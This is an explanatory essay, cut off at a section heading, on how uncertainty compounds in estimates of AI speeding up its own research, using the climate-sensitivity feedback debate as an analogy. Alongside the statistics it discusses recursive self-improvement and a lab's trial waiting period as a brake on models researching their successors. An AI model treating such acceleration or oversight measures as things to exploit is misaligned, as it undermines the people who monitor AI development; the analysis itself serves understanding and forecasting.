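# Compounding uncertainty in estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

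## The feedback loop, the speed-up and the gain formula

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so an improvement in one model can bring the next one sooner. The size of this effect depends on several quantities that researchers can measure only roughly: how much a model helps the people who use it, how much faster research then goes, and how much better the next model is. Researchers estimate the effect by multiplying these quantities and feeding the result back into the calculation. Multiplication compounds the errors, and feedback can enlarge them so much that two estimates based on nearly the same evidence differ widely.

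*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in September 2026. By late November the company had adopted a trial 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help to research the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* likens the wait to a control rod.

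### One pass through the loop

A laboratory trains a model and gives it to its engineers. The model helps them write training code faster, run more experiments and catch more errors. In one experiment, they find a better training method, which makes the next model more capable than it would otherwise have been at that date. The engineers then use that model in their work, so the next round of research starts with a more capable model.

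Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff have handed more of their coding to AI. They wrote code unaided until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents (programs that carry out many steps of work on their own) to edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The company says the last stage, in which agents build and train models themselves, is still in the future, at an unknown date.

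People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but some apply the term to any feedback from models to better models and others only to full autonomy, as two researchers point out in a note for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper the two wrote with seven other economists, instead examines self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of AI software keeps rising with no growth in people or compute (computing power). A feedback loop can exist for years without producing such acceleration, because each discovery also tends to leave harder problems for the next researcher.

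One link in the loop is algorithmic efficiency, which the paper defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. By 2026, developers could match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in one seven-hundredth of the original training time. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a model that is 1 per cent more capable lets a laboratory do 0.6 per cent more research, the elasticity of research effort to capability is 0.6. For larger changes, a constant elasticity works as an exponent, so with an elasticity of 0.5, four times the input gives 4^0.5 = 2 times the output.

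The return to research, r, is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort, when progress is steady. A laboratory whose effort doubles every year while its efficiency doubles every two years has an r of 0.5. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) expresses r as the number of times output doubles when input doubles, and uses an example to show why r = 1 matters once outputs supply the new inputs. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1 per cent. If inputs double to 400 and output also doubles, to 40 (r = 1), the system reinvests 4 units and its inputs still grow by 1 per cent. If output instead quadruples, to 80 (r = 2), growth rises to 2 per cent, and another doubling of inputs at the same r raises it to 4 per cent.

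### Four quantities called "speed-up"

A claim that AI makes research ten times faster can refer to a single task, a whole research team, algorithmic progress or the capability of the finished models. These speed-ups differ because each one after the first also depends on something that AI does not speed up as much.

Uplift on a task is how many times more productive someone is at that task with AI than without it. One example is Anthropic's count of code, which found that its engineers ship eight times as much per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Uplift across the whole job is lower if AI speeds up the other work less. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's week, AI makes it ten times faster, and the other work takes as long as before. The same work then needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, an uplift of about 1.8. Anthropic's data, reported in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry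 level tech jobs?*, show where some of the time goes. The company's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, and the work of setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

A whole team's uplift covers everything its members do. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) describes a tenfold uplift as every researcher living through ten working days for each day that passes outside. That is worth more than having ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

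Even a team like that needs compute to test its ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that each has an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold uplift in labour only doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Capability progress speeds up by even less, because capability also grows with training compute. To double the pace of capability progress, algorithmic progress must be 3 times as fast if algorithms supply half of the growth in capability (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds.

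Cotra worked backwards through this chain, starting from the estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

| Quantity | What it compares | Figure for Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on a person's own tasks | Output with and without AI on that work | About 12 (staff self-reports) |
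| Uplift of the research team | All research labour with and without AI | 4 to 9 at the start of the acceleration, perhaps 10 now (Cotra) |
| Algorithmic progress | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 to 3 (Cotra) |
| Capability progress | Growth of model capability | About 2 (METR) |

So "twelve times" and "twice" can both be fair descriptions of the same company in the same month. The agreement between the top two rows is weaker support than it looks. The self-reports come from informal polls and interviews about people's own work, and the tenfold figure, which Cotra calls very uncertain, depends on her assumptions about compute and her allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

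The twofold figure compares one year with the year before, whereas a progress speed-up in the strict sense compares progress with and without AI's help. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. It also withheld more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge how convincing the data are, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complains.

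Claude's 26 per cent share of the work does not measure any kind of speed-up. If the staff did as much as before and Claude's work were additional, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times what the staff did alone. But Claude may lead some work that nobody would have given to a person.

### The gain

A speed-up describes how fast research is going at some moment. The gain describes how much the feedback loop amplifies an improvement. It is the improvement's total effect, including feedback, divided by its effect without feedback.

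Suppose researchers find a training method that raises algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, and call that one unit. Better models then help the researchers find a further f units. Those f units are themselves an improvement, and the same share of them returns on the next pass, which adds f × f = f². The pass after that adds f³. The total is

S = 1 + f + f² + f³ + …

Multiplying every term by f gives

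fS = f + f² + f³ + …

The second line contains everything in the first except the 1. Subtracting it leaves S − fS = 1, and so

S = 1/(1 − f).

The gain formula holds only if the feedback factor f is below 1. After n passes the sum is (1 − f^(n+1))/(1 − f), which converges only if f^(n+1) shrinks towards zero. At f = 1, every pass returns as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. Above this threshold, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs.

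The formula also holds for steady growth. If more staff and compute alone would raise algorithmic efficiency at a rate of 30 per cent a year, and any growth produces half as much further growth, the steady rate g satisfies g = 30 + 0.5g. This gives a rate of 60 per cent a year, twice the rate without feedback.

| f | Gain | Gain if f is 0.1 lower | Gain if f is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
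| 0.8 | 5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | no finite value |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6.7 | no finite value |

If f is 0.5, give or take 0.1, the gain is between 1.7 and 2.5, a range many planners could tolerate. If f is 0.8, the same error puts the gain anywhere from 3.3 to 10, which is 1.7 below the central value of 5 or 5 above it. For small errors, the change in the gain is roughly the error in f multiplied by the slope of the curve, 1/(1 − f)², which is the square of the gain. An error of 0.01 in f therefore changes the gain by about 0.04 at f = 0.5 and by about 4 at f = 0.95.

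Nobody measures f directly. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that a product of three such terms exceeds 1. If the true terms multiply to 0.6 and an analyst overestimates each by 10 per cent, the estimate of f becomes 0.6 × 1.1³, or about 0.8. The estimated gain is then about 5, twice the true gain of 2.5, even though errors of 10 per cent would be acceptable in most social science.

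### Lopsided ranges and how analysts simulate them

If f is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, the gain is equally likely to be 2, 2.5, 3.3, 5 or 10. The values of f are symmetric around 0.7, but the gains are skewed, meaning they are not symmetric around any value. The median gain (the middle value) is 3.3, while the mean (the sum divided by five) is about 4.6 because the 10 raises it.

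If the 0.9 is replaced with 0.99, the median gain is still 3.3, but the top value is 100 and the mean rises to about 23, which is not close to any of the five gains. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are likely enough to dominate the mean like this, or to leave the distribution without a finite mean. The gain has this kind of tail when f is uncertain and can come close to 1, so a median and a range are usually more informative than a mean.

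When several inputs are uncertain, listing the cases by hand becomes impractical, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a probability distribution for each input. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, runs the model on those values and records the result, repeating these steps thousands of times. If 9,000 of 10,000 results lie between 1.5 and 12, the analysts report 1.5 to 12 as a 90 per cent range.

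The analyst has to decide what to do with draws at or above the threshold. At f = 1.05, a program that applies 1/(1 − f) returns −20, when the true sum has no limit, and a few such runs can badly distort an average. The analyst also has to decide whether to treat the inputs as correlated. Forethought considers loops through software, chip design and chip production, and notes that their returns are probably correlated, because if extra intelligence does little for research, all of them are weak at once. Drawing correlated returns independently lets high values offset low ones, which makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration look less likely than they are.

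### Uncertain numbers and uncertain equations

So far we have assumed that the equation is right and considered only parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in it. For example, f might be 0.7 or 0.8, and better data would help to settle which. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the equation itself. The formula 1/(1 − f) assumes that every pass through the feedback loop returns the same share, and running more simulations won't test that assumption unless the analyst includes an alternative.

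The assumption matters a good deal. If the loop returns 0.8 of the improvement on the first pass, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of what the previous pass delivered, and nothing after that, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.192 + 0.038, or about 2.5. An analyst who measured the first pass perfectly and applied the formula would get 5. The risk of error is greatest for strong loops, because more of their gain arrives late. At f = 0.5, the original improvement and its first four returns make up 97 per cent of the total. At f = 0.95 they make up only 23 per cent, and the rest depends on the loop staying the same for many more passes.

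There are reasons to expect the effect of better models on research productivity to change. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI helps to improve. If each step initially accounts for half of the compute cost, perfecting one can at most double overall efficiency, and a burst of progress there stalls unless AI also starts to help with the other. The effect could also strengthen, since they find ample evidence that it has been rising recently. The economists say it is not obvious what function describes how human researchers, AI systems and experimental compute combine to produce algorithmic progress, because it depends on poorly understood differences between humans and AI.

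METR's headline measurement is uncertain in both ways. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The method used to calculate such an interval would capture the true value 95 times in 100 if its assumptions held. One of those assumptions is that the index tracks the capability people care about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might be confined to "well-specified tasks". If so, the true figure for broader abilities could lie outside the interval however many more scores Anthropic collected.

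## Climate sensitivity and the long tail of an uncertain feedback

Climate scientists have used the formula 1/(1 − f) with an uncertain f for decades, and have debated its implications in print. They use it to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the Earth's average surface temperature if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays at that level. Without feedback, the rise would be about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds also change. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees through these responses, climate sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − f) °C.

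In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, Roe and Baker (2007) asked why thirty years of better computers and observations had barely narrowed the estimates. The standard range at the time, 2 to 4.5 °C, corresponds to a gain between 1.7 and 3.7, and so to an f between 0.41 and 0.73. They concluded that the range is wide mostly because the formula strongly magnifies errors in f when f is this large.

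In their linear model, the contributions to f add up. One comparison of climate models that they used, by Brian Soden and Isaac Held, gives 0.31 ± 0.04 for water vapour combined with the way temperature changes with height, 0.22 ± 0.12 for clouds and 0.09 ± 0.02 for snow and ice, where each ± is one standard deviation (a measure of typical error). The total is 0.62, and if the errors are independent, its standard deviation is 0.13, the square root of the sum of their squares. Clouds contribute about a third of f but almost nine tenths of the squared error, so studying clouds would do the most to narrow the uncertainty in f, even though water vapour is the stronger feedback.

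### From an error in f to a distribution of gains

For their main illustration, Roe and Baker gave f a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve) with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. At the mean, the gain is 1/0.35, or 2.86, which gives 3.4 °C of warming.

If G is the gain, the slope of its curve is G², so for small errors

uncertainty in the gain ≈ G² × uncertainty in f.

With these values, the formula gives 2.86² × 0.13, or about 1.06, equivalent to 1.3 °C of warming. This is only a first approximation, because the slope changes with f. The gain drops by 0.8 if f is one standard deviation low, at 0.52, but rises by 1.7 if f is one standard deviation high, at 0.78.

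To find the whole distribution of gains, we need a change of variables. A probability density gives the probability per unit of a quantity, so the probability of a narrow band is the density times the width of the band. Each band of f corresponds to one band of gains, and the two must have the same probability:

p(G) × dG = p(f) × df.

Rearranging the gain formula gives f = 1 − 1/G, and differentiating that gives df/dG = 1/G². So

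p(G) = p(f)/G², with f = 1 − 1/G.

If f is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ, substituting the bell curve gives

p(G) = (1/G²) × (1/(σ√(2π))) × exp(−(1 − 1/G − m)²/(2σ²)).

The factor 1/G² produces the lopsided shape. Raising f from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the gain from 2.00 to 2.04, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the gain from 10 to 11.1. Probability near f = 0.9 therefore spreads over a range of gains about 27 times as wide, forming a long, low tail.

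With Roe and Baker's inputs, the most likely warming is 2.8 °C and the median is 3.4 °C. Roe and Armour (2011) calculated in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* that 5 per cent of the distribution lies below 2.1 °C and 5 per cent above 8.6 °C. The 95th percentile is therefore 5.2 °C above the median, while the 5th percentile is only 1.3 °C below it.

Roe and Baker compared this curve with results from climateprediction.net, a project that ran about 5,700 variants of a climate model, and with distributions that other groups had derived by various methods. The curve fitted most of them well, with some differences in the tails. This is good evidence that a simple linear feedback can reproduce the published estimates, but much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since they could share the same simplification.

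### A stable median and an infinite mean

The gain rises with f as long as f is below 1, so the median value of f gives the median gain. With a median f of 0.65, the median gain is 1/(1 − 0.65) = 2.86, whether the standard deviation of f is 0.05 or 0.20.

This result depends on counting values of f at or above 1 as very large gains. Discarding those values lowers the median. With a standard deviation of 0.13, they make up only 0.4 per cent of the distribution, so the change is negligible. With a standard deviation of 0.30, they make up 12 per cent, and discarding them lowers the median gain from 2.9 to 2.5.

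The mean behaves much worse. Suppose the density of f just below 1 is some positive number c. A gain above a large value G requires f to lie between 1 − 1/G and 1. That band is 1/G wide, so its probability is about c/G. The density of the gain is then about c/G², and the tail's contribution to the mean is the integral of

G × c/G² = c/G.

The integral of c/G is c times the natural logarithm of G, which grows without limit as G increases. Each tenfold range of gains (1,000 to 10,000, then 10,000 to 100,000) adds about 2.3c to the mean, so the mean is infinite for any positive c.

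For Roe and Baker's distribution c is about 0.08, so each tenfold range adds only about 0.19. An analyst could easily miss this in a Monte Carlo simulation. In 10,000 draws, roughly one gain will exceed 1,000, and that single draw adds 0.1 or more to the average. A million draws will typically include a gain of tens of thousands, which again adds nearly 0.1. Taking more draws never settles the average. The analyst can force a finite mean by discarding every f above some cut-off, but the choice of cut-off then determines the answer:

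| Largest f kept | Largest possible gain | Median gain | 95th percentile | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Anything below 1 | No limit | 2.9 | 7.1 | Infinite |

Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, point out the infinite mean and suggest distributions of f whose density falls to zero at 1. In one of them, the logarithm of 1 − f is normally distributed. If we give that distribution the same median and standard deviation as Roe and Baker's, the mean gain is about 3.0 and the 95th percentile is 5.0 instead of 7.1. Ordinary measurements of f would hardly distinguish the two distributions, because they differ most near f = 1, where there is almost no data. The mean gain an analyst reports therefore depends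 partly on the shape they choose for the distribution near f = 1.

### Whether better knowledge of f would help

Roe and Baker's most controversial claim was that learning more about f would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. This seems to contradict their error formula, in which the uncertainty in the gain is proportional to the uncertainty in f. Hannart and colleagues accept the formula and the strong amplification near f = 1, and attribute the contradiction to how Roe and Baker measured uncertainty.

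For f, Roe and Baker used the standard deviation. For warming, they looked at the probability of a rise between 4.5 and 8 °C, just above the standard range. Hannart and colleagues recalculated this probability for standard deviations of f between 0.10 and 0.20 and found that it stayed between 0.18 and 0.20, as Roe and Baker had said. But other features of the same distribution change a great deal:

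| Standard deviation of f | Middle half of the distribution | Chance of 4.5–8 °C | Chance of more than 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.4–5.1 °C | 19% | 12% |
| 0.13 | 2.7–4.6 °C | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 2.9–4.2 °C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 3.1–3.8 °C | 5% | Below 0.1% |

Halving the error in f from 0.20 to 0.10 halves the width of the middle half of the distribution, but the chance of 4.5–8 °C hardly changes, because probability enters that interval from above about as fast as it leaves towards the centre. Hannart and colleagues show that the same thing happens with any fixed interval to one side of the centre. The interval holds no probability when there is no uncertainty, because all of it sits at the centre, and very little when the uncertainty is enormous, because nearly all of it lies above or below the interval. As uncertainty grows, the probability in the interval must therefore rise,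 flatten and fall, and Roe and Baker's examples happened to lie on the flat part.

Hannart and colleagues find that, for small errors around f = 0.65, the spread in warming is about 9.8 °C times the spread in f, so reducing the spread in f by 0.01 reduces the spread in warming by roughly 0.1 °C. When the errors are larger, reducing them usually narrows the spread in warming more than proportionally. Hannart and colleagues are right about the meaning of "breadth".

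Roe and Armour replied that the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C remains stubbornly high. When the error in f shrinks, the peak of the curve also moves up towards the median, and so closer to 4.5 °C. By the figures above, halving the error from 0.20 to 0.10 cuts that chance only from 31 to 20 per cent, but it cuts the chance of exceeding 8 °C by more than four-fifths. Whether research on f is worth paying for therefore depends on which threshold matters for the decision.

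### Feedback that changes with the response

Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, object to the equation itself. The formula 1/(1 − f) comes from a linear approximation, which ignores terms in the square and higher powers of the warming. These terms are negligible when the warming is small, but as f approaches 1, the linear term shrinks towards zero and the neglected terms determine the result.

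Keeping the squared term gives

(1 − f) × T/λ + aT² = R.

T is the warming and R is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. The constant λ, about 0.3 °C per watt per square metre, is the warming per unit of heating without feedback. The coefficient a describes how the feedback changes as the planet warms, and if a is positive, the feedback weakens. If a is zero, the equation reduces to the usual formula. At f = 1 the first term vanishes and T = √(R/a), which is finite, so the infinite response came from the approximation.

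Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, agree with the algebra but argue that *a* is too small to matter. In all twelve results they collected from published climate models, *a* was between about −0.06 and 0.06, whereas Zaliapin and Ghil had illustrated their point with values of 0.1, 1 and 10. In four of the twelve, *a* was negative, which makes the long tail worse.

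Roe and Armour measure this asymmetry by dividing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. The ratio is 1 for a symmetric distribution and 4.0 for Roe and Baker's. With a at 0.06, the largest value they found, the ratio is still 2.8. To bring it near 1, a would have to be twenty times larger, at 1.2. Reducing the standard deviation of f from 0.13 to 0.07 would lower the ratio to 2.

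The two sides were partly defending different claims. With a = 0.06, the warming at f = 1 is about 8 °C, and the equation gives a finite answer even above f = 1. Any positive a makes the mean finite for a normally distributed f. The infinite mean therefore depends on f staying exactly constant, while the range remains lopsided under a realistic amount of weakening. If a is negative, feedback strengthens as it operates, and a runaway can begin from an initial f well below 1. At a = −0.06, the equation has no solution once f exceeds about 0.72. The equation is too crude at such temperatures to be a forecast, but it shows that measuring f at one moment is not enough to locate the threshold.

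Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, say that Roe and Baker's expression for *a* leaves out a term and that Roe and Baker still ignore the higher powers. They also note that the long upper tail requires a broad and roughly symmetric distribution of *f*, and that a narrow distribution, or one with a long tail towards low values, would not produce it. Roe and Armour defend the symmetric shape by arguing that *f* is a sum of many feedbacks, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. They add that uncertainty about past heating of the planet is nearly symmetric. These arguments are reasonable for climate, but they support the middle of the curve better than its edge.

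### The choice of a prior

Many estimates of climate sensitivity use Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of the sensitivity is before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the data would be for each value. The result, scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, is the posterior. To stay neutral, analysts often choose a uniform prior, which gives every value in some range the same density.

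But a uniform prior on f is not uniform in warming, because the change of variables above gives warming of T a density proportional to 1/T². Roe and Baker show in their supplementary material that their curve is algebraically the same as a Bayesian result with a uniform prior on f. Using a uniform prior on warming instead removes the factor 1/T² and fattens the tail.

The choice of prior makes a large difference. Suppose the evidence points to an f of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.13. The chance of more than 6 °C of warming is then 12 per cent with a uniform prior on f, 30 per cent with a uniform prior on warming between 0 and 10 °C, and 46 per cent if the prior on warming extends to 20 °C. The choice of range appears neutral, but it affects the result here more than the data do. Without an upper limit the calculation fails, because evidence about f can never fully exclude f = 1 and so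 cannot exclude any temperature, however high.

Annan and Hargreaves (2011) criticised the published estimates in *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*. According to their abstract, reprinted in Curry's *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011), most recent studies gave significant probability to extremely high values, for example more than 5 per cent to warming above 6 °C, and the popular uniform prior has unacceptable properties. Skeptical Science quotes them as finding that the long fat tail "simply disappears" with priors they considered reasonable.

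Estimates of climate sensitivity can depend on a prior even when they aren't described in Bayesian terms. Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, reconstruct the priors implicit in estimates that others had made with informal methods. Some of these priors had odd properties that a researcher might not have chosen deliberately. A prior on f therefore needs as much scrutiny as a measurement of f. A useful check is to convert the prior on f into a prior on the outcome and ask whether anyone believes the result.

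### Warming by a given date

The climate takes a very long time to reach its final warming because the oceans absorb heat slowly. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Baker and Roe (2009) treat this heat uptake as a temporary negative feedback. While it lasts, part of the extra heating goes into deep water instead of warming the surface. If the uptake is proportional to the surface warming, the warming at that stage is 1.2/(1 − f + u), where u is the strength of the uptake. As the oceans approach equilibrium, u falls to zero.

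Take u = 0.2 as an example. If f is 0.52, 0.65 or 0.78, final warming is 2.5, 3.4 or 5.5 °C, a span of 3 °C. With the oceans still absorbing heat, the figures are 1.8, 2.2 and 2.9 °C, a span of only 1.1 °C. The denominator is further from zero, so the same error in f does less damage. The largest responses also take longest to develop, as Roe and Armour note, so most of the upper tail belongs to a distant future. (A forecast of AI progress by a fixed date can benefit in the same way, because each pass through the loop takes time.)

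But uncertainty about sensitivity persists over a century. Dorheim, Mu and colleagues use a simple climate model to examine how different priors on sensitivity broaden the range of projected temperatures for 2081–2100.

### Evidence about the outcome

In the dispute over f, climate scientists narrowed the range mainly by combining what they knew about feedbacks with evidence of how much the Earth had warmed or cooled in the past, rather than by measuring f much better.

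Evidence about the outcome is especially useful in the tail. Gains of 5 and 10 correspond to f values of 0.8 and 0.9. Studies of individual feedbacks would need to be very precise to distinguish these values, but the Earth's final response to a given change would be twice as large at the higher gain. Suppose the evidence about f implies a 12 per cent chance that sensitivity exceeds 6 °C, and an independent record of past temperatures is one-tenth as probable if sensitivity is that high as if it is lower. Combining the two reduces the chance to 0.012/(0.012 + 0.88), or about 1.3 per cent.

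Recent warming alone cannot rule out a high climate sensitivity. Roe and Armour estimated sensitivity from an observed warming of 0.76 ± 0.11 °C and a net heating of 0.90 ± 0.55 watts per square metre. Pollution particles that reflect sunlight have offset an unknown part of the greenhouse effect, so the net heating behind the observed warming might be almost zero. The estimate divides warming by net heating, and dividing by a number that could be close to zero produces the same long tail as dividing by 1 − f. Their 5th and 95th percentiles for sensitivity were 1.5 and 12.1 °C, an even more lopsided range than the one from feedbacks.

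Sherwood and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined studies of individual feedbacks, the historical record and evidence from the distant past. They found a two-in-three chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, and this range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C when they varied their assumptions. The cooling of the last ice age was strong evidence against values above 4.5 °C. The sixth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (2021) also combined several kinds of evidence and gave a best estimate of 3 °C. Its likely range was 2.5 to 4 °C, narrower than the fifth report's 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

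In 2011, Roe and Armour expected that progress on the tail would probably come from combining estimates or from comparing models with observations in more detail than a global average. They also warned that it is hard to tell whether the estimates are independent. If two of them rely on the same doubtful assumption about pollution particles, multiplying them counts that assumption twice and makes the combined range too narrow.

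### What carries over to AI research

The error formula, the stable median and the effect of the prior do not depend on the physics of the atmosphere. They follow from dividing by 1 − f, an uncertain number that can come close to zero. An estimate of how much feedback amplifies AI progress will therefore have all three properties wherever f is roughly constant. The 1/G² tail can also occur outside climate science, but it requires a constant f and a positive probability density at f = 1.

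The symmetric distribution of f is harder to transfer to AI research. Climate feedbacks add, whereas the strength of the AI research loop is a product of elasticities, and products of many uncertain terms tend towards a log-normal distribution, which has a longer upper tail. If f is log-normal with a median of 0.65 and about the same relative error as Roe and Baker's (20 per cent), it has a 1.6 per cent chance of being at or above 1, against 0.4 per cent for their normal curve. The 95th percentile of the gain rises from about 7 to about 10. For a given relative error, the absolute error in a product also grows with its size, so a 20 per cent error is 0.13 at f = 0.65 but 0.18 at f = 0.9, where the gain is far more sensitive to it.

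Roe and Baker could also exclude an f of 1 or more as physically impossible. In AI research, an f above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration, and an analyst who excludes it has assumed the answer to one of the main questions. It is better to report the probability that f reaches 1 separately from the distribution of the gain when f is below 1.

Whether f is constant has to be tested empirically in both fields. Climate researchers can do this by running models at several temperatures, as in the twelve results that Roe and Baker collected, but AI researchers have no comparably tested model of their own field. They also have no equivalent of the ice age, a large past change whose causes and final effect are known well enough to rule out the highest gains.

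## Estimating how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most explicit attempt to quantify the feedback factor in AI research. They calculate how strong the feedback loop must be for self-sustaining acceleration and conclude that it is probably not that strong yet. But one of the three numbers in their formula is missing, and the conclusion depends on the value assumed for it. In their note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

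### The three factors

The feedback factor is the product of three responses, along the loop from algorithmic efficiency to capability, on to research effort and back to efficiency:

f = r × p × k

- r is the return to research.
- p is the research response, the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
- k is the capability response, the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1.

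Research effort here is a single index that combines staff, compute for experiments and AI systems doing research.

The return to research takes account of ideas getting harder to find. Suppose 1 per cent more effort raises the rate of discovery by u per cent, and 1 per cent more existing efficiency raises it by v per cent. Progress accelerates with people and compute fixed if 1 per cent more efficiency raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent in total. Existing efficiency contributes v directly and u × p × k through better models, so the condition is

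v + u × p × k > 1.

If v is below 1, moving it to the right-hand side and dividing by 1 − v gives

(u/(1 − v)) × p × k > 1.

The ratio r equals u/(1 − v). When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the boost from growing effort, u × (growth rate of effort), offsets the drag from harder problems, (1 − v) × (growth rate of efficiency). Analysts can therefore find r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, without measuring u and v separately.

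Cunningham and colleagues base r on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so r = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. They set k to 6.5, the slope of models' ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. On their figures, either would add 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. They have "almost no evidence" about p, because studies of uplift don't report how much more capable the models had become.

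### The 15 per cent threshold

With r = 1 and k = 6.5, f reaches 1 when p = 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent (closer to 17 per cent with an exact conversion from the logarithm). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach f = 1 if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

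Cunningham and colleagues judge whether the real figure is that high by looking back to February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. No study had conclusively shown an uplift by then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in a survey published in April 2026. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 per cent per point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true value even lower.

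They leave the comparison there, but their inputs also imply a value for f. In logarithms, p is ln 4/16, or 0.087, so

f = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

By the same arithmetic, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be e^(16/6.5), or nearly 12, for f to reach 1.

The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, but the threshold applies to the latest step. Suppose uplift rose from 1 to 2 over the first 12 points and from 2 to 4 over the last 4. The average would still be 9 per cent, but over the last 4 points p would be (ln 2)/4, or 0.17, and f would be about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues think the research response is probably rising, and note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

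Anthropic's newer figures could fit such a rise. According to The Indian Express, staff reported a twelvefold uplift from the company's best internal model in October 2026, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With k at 6.5, a doubling implies an f above 1 for that step if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers. Even if individual uplift did double, research effort as a whole would grow by less.

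### A second route to the research response

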